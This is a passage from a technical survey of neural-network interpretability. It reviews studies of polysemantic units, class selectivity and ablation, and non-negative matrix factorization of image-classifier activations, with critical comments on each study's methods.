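The connections in InceptionV1 also provide evidence. Olah and colleagues found that mixed4c has a unit devoted to cars, and that the next layer spreads its output over several units that mostly detect dogs. Because the network represents cars separately from dogs before mixing them, visual resemblance is an unlikely explanation in this case. Researchers can look for similar evidence in a single unit by tracing which earlier units drive each of its responses.

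### Fitting formulas to units

A few striking examples are weak evidence of how common such units are. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) estimated their share among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained to recognize types of places. To describe the units, they used images in which people had marked the regions belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts and colours.

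They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image and marked the positions where its value was in the top 0.5% for that unit. They then scored each concept by its intersection over union (IoU), which compares the marked positions with those that people had labelled:

IoU = (positions both marked and labelled) / (positions marked, labelled or both)

Network Dissection, an earlier method, labels each unit with the single concept that scores highest. Mu and Andreas searched for logical formulas instead. Their search starts from single concepts, combines them with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula covered pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, but excluded football fields,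 and its IoU was 0.17.

Mu and Andreas then examined 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas whose concepts clearly belonged together, such as kinds of towers. Another 10 had formulas for a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water or a river that is not blue. For the remaining 28, the concepts looked unrelated but the image regions shared a visual property. One of these units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", appeared to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

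These 28 units support the objection that people can miss a shared property. Someone who read only the formulas might have called 68 of the 128 units polysemantic, including these 28 (41% of the 68), which were ruled out by looking at the images. Some of the remaining 40 may also respond to a single property that Mu and Andreas did not notice, in which case the 31% estimate is too high. But people also see patterns that mean nothing, and if "vertical rails" is one of them, the true share could be higher.

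Even if the human judgements were all correct, sampling error means the share in the whole layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 38%. The figure also comes from only one layer of one network, which was trained to recognize places rather than the objects in ImageNet.

The formulas are also a fairly weak basis for the judgements. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, but the average formula still matched less than a tenth of the combined area. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a coarse map enlarged to image size cannot follow the outlines of objects. The rest may come from noise or unlabelled concepts. Longer formulas can also raise the IoU artificially, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. A search allowed ten concepts can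 therefore include some that have little to do with the unit's main behaviour, and a reader may mistake them for extra meanings.

The work on InceptionV1 includes no comparable percentage. Olah and colleagues wrote that networks often contain polysemantic units, but that most of the units they had studied were understandable. Their Circuits project later sorted the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families such as line, curve and boundary detectors. Many units in mixed3b, the last of these layers, were hard to describe simply. Some seemed to be partly formed detectors for animal body parts but also responded to many other things. These units may not all be polysemantic, because some may partly represent a concept that a later layer completes, and the researchers had spent only a few minutes on many units.

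### An index with a null model

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace the human judge with a formula. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each unit in layer3 and layer4 of a ResNet-50. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, turned each patch into a vector, and k-means sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. Gupta and Kumar then computed three scores:

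- S measures how well separated the clusters are, by comparing each patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one.
- Q measures how closely the clusters follow the class labels of the images.
- D compares each cluster's average with 1,602 short texts, and is high when the best match is much closer than the second best.

Each score can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compared it with a null distribution, the scores expected from data without the relevant structure. They expressed the difference in standard deviations and mapped it to a range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance level. The index is the product of the three results, so it is high only when all three are high. A unit at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

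A randomly chosen real unit from layer4 had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher on the index than a randomly chosen null case, and a unit from layer3 had a 94.0% chance. But these results depend on null models that have serious problems.

Gupta and Kumar made the null data for S by rotating all of a unit's patch vectors together. Rotation preserves the distances between the vectors, and so preserves any clusters. The rotated data should therefore have the same S as the original, apart from rounding and the random starting points of k-means. If the null model worked as described, it cannot explain the perfect separation reported for S alone.

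The null data for Q came from shuffling the cluster assignments, which tests whether the clusters match the class labels more closely than chance. But CLIP places similar objects close together, so clusters of almost any varied set of photographs would probably pass, even if the photographs had nothing to do with the unit. A better comparison would use randomly chosen patches, or patches from units known to have one meaning.

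D has a different weakness. It gives higher scores to clusters that are easy to name but does not measure whether their names differ. A unit with one cluster of terriers and another of spaniels could score well on all three parts, although most people would say it responds to dogs.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters have a causal effect on activation. For ten high-scoring units in layer4, they replaced the patch that activated the unit most. Using a patch from the same cluster increased the activation, while using one from the unit's other cluster reduced it significantly. They took this as evidence that the unit responds to the specific features they had found. But both clusters consist of patches that activated the unit strongly, so a polysemantic unit should respond well to either. The drop suggests that the rest of the image matters, or that the two clusters are not independent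 causes of activation.

The index was higher in layer4 than in layer3, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as polysemanticity increasing with depth. The increase could also come from the index itself, which gives higher scores to clusters that match class names and short texts, because later layers respond more to things that have names. The ranking of units was also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with those based on 50, and D scores from a different text model correlated at 0.21 with the originals. Gupta and Kumar set no cutoff above which a unit counts as polysemantic, so their results do not give a share of polysemantic units to compare with Mu and Andreas's 31%.

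### What a count depends on

The snow unit in ResNet-50 also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Whether a unit like this counts as monosemantic or polysemantic depends on how many of its weaker responses a researcher includes. The studies above used very different cutoffs of nine images, 50 patches, 1,000 images or 0.5% of all positions. Including weaker responses usually adds new kinds of image, but those responses may have little effect on the network.

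La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's non-zero activations into clusters from low to high and fitted a separate formula of concepts to each range. The types of concept in the formulas changed with the activation threshold, and changed differently at the low and high ends. Preliminary experiments also indicated that the network uses several ranges to make a decision. A unit can therefore look uninterpretable at the top of its range and interpretable lower down, or the reverse.

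Counts also depend on what the judge accepts as one concept. Anyone who accepts "something underwater" can group turtles, divers and sharks together, though the bells and trucks still don't fit. Cat faces and cat legs could be one meaning of 4e:55 or two. Using CLIP or class labels makes the judgement repeatable, but the result then depends on how CLIP or the labels group things.

The evidence for a single function is much stronger for the curve detectors in mixed3b. Images that activate these units moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at slightly wrong angles. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle began to respond. They found nothing in the weights to suggest that anything other than curves activates these units, although they did not understand the role of many small weights. When they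 set the weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

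## Class selectivity and the importance of single units (2018 onward)

Deciding how many meanings a unit has takes a human judge or a substitute such as CLIP. Class selectivity is easier to measure because it uses the class labels that every image in a classification dataset already has. It is how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the other classes on average. Since 2018, researchers have removed selective units from trained networks and have also trained networks to have fewer of them. Some concluded that studying single units can be misleading, but how widely that conclusion applies depends on what class selectivity measures.

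### An index built from class averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the score from neuroscience. For each test image, they averaged a unit's values over all positions, then averaged the results over the images in each class. If m is the average for the class with the highest response, and r is the average over all the other classes, then

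selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

This index does not measure whether a unit is monosemantic, and a polysemantic unit can score higher than a monosemantic one. Suppose there are ten classes, and a polysemantic unit responds with 2 to cats, 2 to cars and 0 to the rest. Then m = 2 and r = 2/9 ≈ 0.22, so its selectivity is 1.78/2.22 = 0.8. A monosemantic fur detector that responds with 2 to five kinds of furry animal and 0 to the rest has r = 8/9 ≈ 0.89, so its selectivity is only 1.11/2.89 ≈ 0.38.

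The gap grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to two unrelated classes scores 0.998, while a unit that responds equally to 500 related classes scores 0.33. A curve detector would also score low, because nearly every class of photograph contains curves.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's value provides about the class and can be high for a unit that is informative about several classes. The results were similar. But mutual information, like the selectivity index, does not measure whether the classes a unit responds to have anything in common.

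### Cumulative ablation and memorization

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorize their training data. They reasoned that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so damaging any one direction is more likely to impair the network.

To test this, they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. For some copies of each network, they shuffled a fraction of the labels among the training images. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing.

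They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training images. This is called cumulative ablation, whereas single-unit ablation removes one unit at a time. In the two convolutional networks, they removed units only from the last three layers. Accuracy started near 100% in every network and fell to chance once all the units were gone, but it fell much faster in networks trained on shuffled labels. Networks with more shuffled labels did not always lose accuracy faster than those with fewer.

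Fixing units at their average value did more damage than fixing them at zero, perhaps because a ReLU unit is often exactly zero on real images, so later layers were trained with zero as a common input.

Removing units tests only the directions that line up with units. To test random directions as well, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the memorizing networks were again more sensitive to the noise.

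The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on ordinary CIFAR-10, varying the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The 200 networks fell into separate clusters, which may be an artifact of the training procedure, but the relationship between performance on new images and resistance to ablation also appeared within clusters.

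Across another 192 CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 96 different settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When Morcos and colleagues drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the five most accurate 83% of the time. Cumulative ablation may therefore help researchers choose between networks without a separate test set, at least on simple data.

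### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, which should discourage a network from depending on any single unit. But a network could still memorize its training data by storing just enough copies of the same information to survive the loss of that fraction. Consistent with this, Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout and found that, as units were removed after training, networks trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy up to the dropout fraction. Beyond it, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels.

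Batch normalization rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and spread across a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to ablation. Their units were less class-selective but had higher mutual information with the class, so each unit carried information about more classes. This raised the possibility that a network can perform well without selective units.

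### Selectivity and the damage from removing one unit

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss. On MNIST, the rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units was also no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

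They suggested that selective units might even harm performance, and that studying highly selective units or optimizing images for single units may be misleading. However, they did not measure selectivity for features and said their results might not extend to it.

A unit with low class selectivity is not necessarily polysemantic. In early layers, an edge detector that helps to recognize every class has low selectivity, even if it responds to only one feature. The negative correlation between selectivity and importance in these layers may mean only that general-purpose units matter more than specialized ones.

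Ukita (2018) found a different result for orientation selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers edges at one angle. Removing units with high orientation selectivity did more harm than removing those with low selectivity. An edge detector can score high on orientation selectivity and near zero on class selectivity, so evidence about class selectivity does not show whether selective units in general are important.

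### Damage to individual classes

Removing a unit that matters for one class can have a negligible effect on overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured how removing units affected accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and ResNet-18, each on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 types of scene.

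Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Some classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, which offset part of the loss.

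Comparing the damage with selectivity explains why the two groups reached different conclusions. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but they found that it does more damage to accuracy on the class that suffers most. The sum of the absolute weights in a unit's filter predicted both kinds of damage.

They also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the Places AlexNet and tested it on two other copies. The classifier was right for 38% of units when given each unit's selectivity for every class, and for 39% when given how well the unit's activations matched labelled visual concepts. Random guessing would be right for less than 0.3%.

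The largest loss among 365 classes may be partly due to chance, because the class is selected for having lost the most. This is a bigger concern for ImageNet, where each validation image accounts for 2 percentage points of its class's accuracy. Chance is unlikely to explain a 50-point loss on the 200 waterfall images, especially for a unit whose top-activating images show waterfalls.

To see how groups of units contribute to a class, Zhou and colleagues removed units greedily, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on one chosen class. Averaged over all the classes in Places, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing random sets of units had a negligible effect. Zhou and colleagues describe only one validation set, so they probably chose the units and measured the damage on the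 same images, which would somewhat exaggerate the difference between chosen and random units.

They also removed random directions instead of units, which did less damage to individual classes. Batch normalization and dropout both reduced the damage from removing single units, so how much a class relies on one unit depends partly on how the network was trained. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer also reduced the number of units in that layer that matched a labelled concept, and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

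*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes and some not at all.

If removing a unit hurts classification of particular classes, the unit has a specialized role, but it doesn't necessarily have a single meaning. One unit in the ImageNet AlexNet responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurts classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes look unrelated, but the images that activate the unit share a visible property. Removing a unit like 4e:55 could affect a similarly mixed set of classes without any shared property. Researchers still have to look at what activates a unit to tell the two cases apart.

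### Training networks to be more or less selective

All these experiments removed units from trained networks, whose remaining units had learned to work alongside the missing one. They could not show whether a network needs to develop selective units. They can also miss an essential function that several units share. If three units each detect wheels, removing any one of them may do little harm even though the network depends on detecting wheels. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found a weak relation between a single unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed units in groups.

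Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling selectivity during training. The index is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to raise or lower it. They added it to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the network gives high probability to the correct class. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over layers, so that later layers with more units would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective.

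If networks need selective units, penalizing them should reduce accuracy no matter what the other units learn. Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs), and a ResNet-20 and a version of VGG16 (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting of α.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
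|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.03 | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. In the ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. The ResNet-20 also developed many dead units, which never activate, but preventing them with a modified ReLU did not restore accuracy.

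When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity in only the first three layers, accuracy rose in the ResNet-18 and barely changed in the ResNet-20. When they penalized it in only the last three layers, accuracy rose by less than half a point at best in the ResNet-18 and fell in the ResNet-20. Selectivity therefore seems less necessary in early layers than in late ones.

These experiments are much better evidence than ablation that a network can do without class-selective units. They do not show that the change in selectivity caused the ResNet-18's extra 2 points, because an added penalty can improve accuracy on new images just by reducing overfitting.

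### Whether the selectivity was still there

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its class-selective responses from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They compared the layers of different networks using a measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. The layers of penalized networks differed more from those of ordinary networks than from each other. They also searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest possible selectivity. The selectivity of these directions fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not moved all of the selectivity into combinations of units.

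However, the best directions were always more selective than the units, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty barely changed the directions' selectivity. The search also required the directions to be at right angles to each other. If a layer had many selective directions that overlapped, as in superposition, the search could have missed most of them.

Adding a constant to a unit's response also lowers the index. A unit that responds with 2 to cats and 0 to everything else has a selectivity of 1. If its response rises by 10 for every image, its averages become 12 and 10, and its selectivity falls to 2/22 ≈ 0.09. The next layer can subtract the constant, so no information about cats is lost. In their search, Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each direction's lowest value before computing the index, which partly guards against this effect. Constants therefore probably do not explain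 the whole reduction, but a unit with an index near zero may still distinguish classes well.

### Natural corruptions and adversarial images

The best level of selectivity also depends on the images a network has to handle. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested their networks on images with corruptions such as noise or changes in brightness and contrast. They also tested them on adversarial images, which had small pixel changes calculated from the network's own gradients to cause errors.

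Low selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. For the ResNet-18, average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. A ResNet-50 improved on 14 of 15 types, and the ResNet-20 on 14 of the 19 in its dataset. The gains generally persisted after Leavitt and Morcos adjusted for differences in accuracy on clean images.

The more selective ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks kept more of their accuracy as the adversarial changes to the pixels grew larger, although the pattern was less regular in the ResNet-20. The outputs of the more selective networks changed less in response to small changes in the input, which may explain the advantage. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

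Training for robustness to corruptions in turn lowered selectivity, and training on adversarial images raised it. So the claim that selectivity is harmful holds for ordinary and corrupted test images, but not for every use of a network.

### Selective units early in training

It is unclear why ordinary training produces selective units if they are unnecessary. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the index while training ResNet-50s on ImageNet. It rose sharply in all four stages of the network within the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three stages, but stayed high in the last.

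They also removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the network's last stage, this did more damage than removing units at random, which makes sense so close to the output. In the first three stages, random removal always did more damage. But removing selective units did more harm early in training than later, at least in the first and third stages.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the first three stages with α = −20. When the penalty began before training, accuracy suffered for as long as the penalty stayed on, but a network penalized only after one to five epochs did almost as well as an ordinary one. They concluded that selective units are crucial during the first epoch and that those in the finished network are mostly left over from early training.

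Ranadive and colleagues speculate that an untrained network is close to linear, so later layers can make crude decisions by passing on class-selective responses from earlier ones. They found that early and late layers responded much more similarly in the first few epochs than later on, which fits this explanation, but they did not identify how early selectivity helps the network learn.

"Crucial" may be too strong, because the network recovered its lost accuracy by epoch 20 when the penalty was switched off after four epochs. The penalty was also very large. At a selectivity of 0.3 it would add 6 to the loss, while a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of only about 6.9. It might therefore disrupt early training for reasons unrelated to selective units. With a much weaker penalty (α = −1), the starting time made little difference. Forcing selectivity up in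 the first epochs also reduced accuracy.

### Tests in 2026

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) ran a similar experiment on a general-purpose audio model, identifying class-specific units and switching them off. On a dataset of music genres, removing 26 units shared by "classical" and "jazz" changed the model's accuracy on particular genres, while removing random units had no effect. On a speech dataset, removing random units did have small effects, but they were scattered across the classes. These results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues on damage to individual classes. They also show that researchers use "class-specific" loosely, since each of the 26 units served two classes.

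*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) studies individual weights rather than units. It ranks every weight in a network by absolute size and measures how much of the accuracy depends on each part of the ranking, partly by removing weights and retraining. This tests the common assumption in network compression that small weights are safe to delete, but it does not test what any unit responds to.

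### What low selectivity means for studying units

The experiments do give researchers a reason not to study only the units that respond to one class. These units make memorable examples, but in early and middle layers they are often less important to overall accuracy than the other units. An account of the network based on them would be unrepresentative even if it described each one correctly.

Class selectivity is not a reliable measure of how easy a unit is to understand. An easily understood curve detector would score low, while a more confusing unit that responds to both cats and cars would score high.

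The networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained to have almost no class selectivity would allow a more direct test. If their units still responded to single features such as curves, textures or parts of objects, studying units one at a time would work as well as in an ordinary network. If the units responded to unrelated things, the penalty on class selectivity would have made the network harder to interpret with little or no loss of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity for classes rather than features, so their results don't show which is true.

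## Non-negative matrix factorization of activations (2018 onward)

Removing one unit at a time can miss a function that several units share. In 2018, two teams began to look for such groups directly by applying non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the activations of trained image classifiers. Because NMF allows no negative numbers in the codes Z or the dictionary D, each atom is a weighted group of units that tend to be active together.

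### Parts that can only be added

*Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) compared NMF with PCA and clustering on 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19×19 pixels. Each method had 49 atoms. Clustering allows only one atom per face, so its atoms were whole faces. PCA's atoms also covered the whole image, and some looked like distorted faces. NMF's atoms were small patches that resembled mouths, noses and other facial parts.

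The difference arises because atoms can cancel each other in PCA but not in NMF. A PCA atom can add too much brightness around the mouth if another atom subtracts the excess, so a single atom may not resemble anything in the data. NMF atoms can only add, so an atom fits a face well only if nearly all of the atom belongs in that face. This favours small parts that many faces share. Many entries of Z and D also end up at exactly zero, although NMF has no sparsity penalty.

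Lee and Seung also applied NMF to word counts from encyclopedia articles, where each atom was a group of words that occur together. The word "lead" had a high weight in two atoms, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". NMF separated the two meanings of "lead" using the words that occurred with it. Ideally, it would separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit in the same way.

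They warned that NMF would not find parts in every collection of images. Finding the parts of objects photographed from very different viewpoints, for example, probably requires a model with several layers.

### The objective and the updates

With squared error as the measure of fit, NMF looks for the Z and D that minimize

‖A − ZD‖², with every entry of Z and D at least zero

The 1999 experiments used a different measure, derived from a model of noise in the pixels, but squared error gave similar results. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple update rule for each measure and proved that the fit never gets worse from one step to the next. For squared error, the rule for the amount of atom j in activation vector i is

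zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ × (aᵢ·dⱼ) / (âᵢ·dⱼ)

where âᵢ is the current reconstruction of aᵢ. If the reconstruction contains too little of the atom, the ratio is above 1 and the code entry grows. If it contains too much, the entry shrinks. For example, take the activation vector (2, 0, 2) and the atom (1, 0, 1), with a current code entry of 1 and no other atom active. The reconstruction is (1, 0, 1), the ratio is 4/2, and the entry becomes 2, which is exactly right.

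The rule for the atoms has the same form. For the weight of unit u in atom j, it is

dⱼᵤ ← dⱼᵤ × (Σᵢ zᵢⱼaᵢᵤ) / (Σᵢ zᵢⱼâᵢᵤ)

The algorithm starts from positive numbers and alternates between the two rules. It only multiplies entries by non-negative ratios, so none can become negative.

### Two small tables

Suppose three units give these values on three image patches:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
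|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Patch C | 2 | 3 | 2 |

NMF with two atoms can reproduce the table exactly. The atoms are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the codes for the three patches are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). The first atom represents a pair of units that are active together, and the second represents a single unit. No other pair of non-negative atoms fits exactly, apart from changes of order and scale.

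PCA describes the same table less clearly, because both of its atoms mix units 1 and 3 with unit 2. After PCA subtracts the average patch, its atoms are about (−0.47, 0.75, −0.47) and (0.53, 0.66, 0.53).

NMF finds the pair because it is limited to two atoms. With three atoms, the three separate units would also fit exactly, so squared error would not favor the pair.

A second table shows how NMF can separate the two meanings of a polysemantic unit. Suppose unit 1 responds only to cats, unit 3 only to cars, and unit 2 to both. A patch with a cat gives activations (2, 1, 0), a patch with a car gives (0, 1, 2), and a patch with both gives (2, 2, 2). NMF with two atoms returns (2, 1, 0) for cats and (0, 1, 2) for cars. It divides unit 2's activity according to which other units are active, just as it divided the word "lead" between metals and law.

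This works only because each feature activates a unit that stays at zero for the other feature, and because some patches contain only a cat and others only a car. If fur and wheels both activate every unit, as in the two-unit layer with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), other non-negative atoms fit equally well.

### Activations with negative values

NMF suits a layer that ends in a ReLU, because the activations are never negative. But NMF cannot represent a feature that suppresses a unit another feature activates, since each atom can only add to a unit's activation.

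Before a ReLU, or in networks with other activation functions, some activations are negative. Non-negative atoms added in non-negative amounts cannot produce a vector such as (−1, 2). The simplest remedy, used in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), sets the negative values to zero before factorization, which discards whatever information they carried. Semi-NMF instead lets the atoms have negative entries and keeps the codes non-negative.

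Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to fully connected layers of language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They found that related features reuse particular combinations of units, which suggests that the features form a hierarchy. Researchers have also used semi-NMF as a baseline when splitting single units of image classifiers. Its drawback is that atoms can cancel each other, unlike in NMF, so the explanation for why NMF found readable parts of faces only partly applies.

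### Groups of units in one image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used NMF to reduce the activations of a single photograph to a few "neuron groups". Each group has an atom, which gives the weight of every unit, and a map of how strongly the group is present at each position. A researcher can optimize an image for the atom and lay the map over the photograph. To estimate how much the group raised or lowered a class score, the researcher can multiply the group's contribution to the activations by the gradient of that score and sum the products.

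The article reports that NMF's groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, although they represented the activations less efficiently. This was the researchers' impression from using the method, and they did not measure it.

The article also proposes factorizing attributions (activation times gradient) instead of activations when the goal is to find out what caused a decision, because a group of units can be very active without affecting the network's output.

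A variant for linking two layers can divide a single unit. It estimates how much each activation in the earlier layer contributes to each of N groups in the later layer, then replaces every unit with N copies and divides the unit's value among them in proportion to the size of those contributions. If a unit contributes to a cat group at one position and a car group at another, most of its activity goes to a different copy at each position, and NMF tends to put those copies in different atoms. The article presents this as a provisional design and does not test whether it separates the meanings of polysemantic units.

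### Deep Feature Factorization

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied NMF to a set of images at once. They stacked the activation vectors from every position of every image into one table, so the same atoms had to describe all the images. Each column of Z then gave one heat map per image, showing where its atom was present.

One test used photographs of a gymnast and activations from VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. With one atom, NMF marked most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs. A third atom separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. NMF fits each dictionary from scratch, and its objective does not require larger dictionaries to subdivide the atoms of smaller ones, so the nesting is some evidence that the activations themselves have this structure. The method also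 separated people, animals and pyramids in holiday photographs, although ImageNet has no class for pyramids.

Collins and colleagues measured the overlap (IoU) between heat maps and regions that people had labelled. With one atom and some sharpening of the heat maps, the method beat earlier techniques at outlining a shared object on elephants (76% against 75%) and pyramids (70% against 57%). It was far behind on the other three sets: the Taj Mahal (51% against 91%), the gymnast (52% against 94%) and the Statue of Liberty (62% against 94%). It did better at drawing boxes around the main object in a larger collection with 20 classes, getting 43.5% of the images right against 42.0% for the best earlier method.

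For parts of objects, NMF usually matched human labels best with three to five atoms, but the network may distinguish more parts than that. In photographs of motorbikes, two atoms marked the top and bottom of the wheels, which the labels did not separate. With a fourth atom, NMF also found the riders, who appeared in 60% of the photographs.

These results show that some directions in a layer correspond to recognizable parts. Single units may also correspond to these parts, but Collins and colleagues did not compare their atoms with the best single unit for each part.

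### A dictionary for each class

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE fits a separate dictionary to the images of each class. It grew out of ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters the segments by their activations. ACE discards some segments and assigns each of the others to one cluster, so it is hard to work back from the clusters to the network's output. In ICE, a researcher can multiply the codes by the atoms, replace the original activations with the result, and run the rest of the network.

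The calculation is especially simple in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because only averaging and a linear layer follow it. The score for a class is

score = Σⱼ z̄ⱼ(dⱼ·w) + r̄·w + b

Here z̄ⱼ is the average amount of atom j in the image, w contains the class's weights, r̄ is the average residual left by the reconstruction, and b is a constant. The contributions of each atom and of the residual to the score are therefore exact. In earlier layers, the contributions are only estimates because the score does not depend linearly on the activations.

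The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes a related method by Saini and Papalexakis that factorizes input pixels and single neurons together with the filters. The method links atoms to parts of the image more directly but needs much more memory.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and k-means, using dictionaries of 5 to 50 atoms for every ImageNet class and for 200 species of birds. They measured how often the network predicted the same class from the reconstructed activations, and how much the class scores changed. PCA did best on both measures. NMF came close, though the gap grew with the number of atoms, and k-means did worst. This order is unsurprising because PCA by construction has the lowest squared error on the data it was fitted to for any given number of atoms. With 30 or more atoms, replacing the real activations with NMF or PCA reconstructions lowered accuracy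 by 2–5%. The test included only the top five classes as candidates, which makes agreement easier.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants to compare how well people understand the atoms, and gave each participant atoms from a single method and network. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five atoms it matched, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Five example images represented each atom.

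| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but significantly better than k-means only for Inception-V3. Participants who saw PCA's atoms for the ImageNet ResNet-50 were about as confident as those who saw NMF's, at 78% on average, but were right only about half as often. People's confidence that they understand an atom is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

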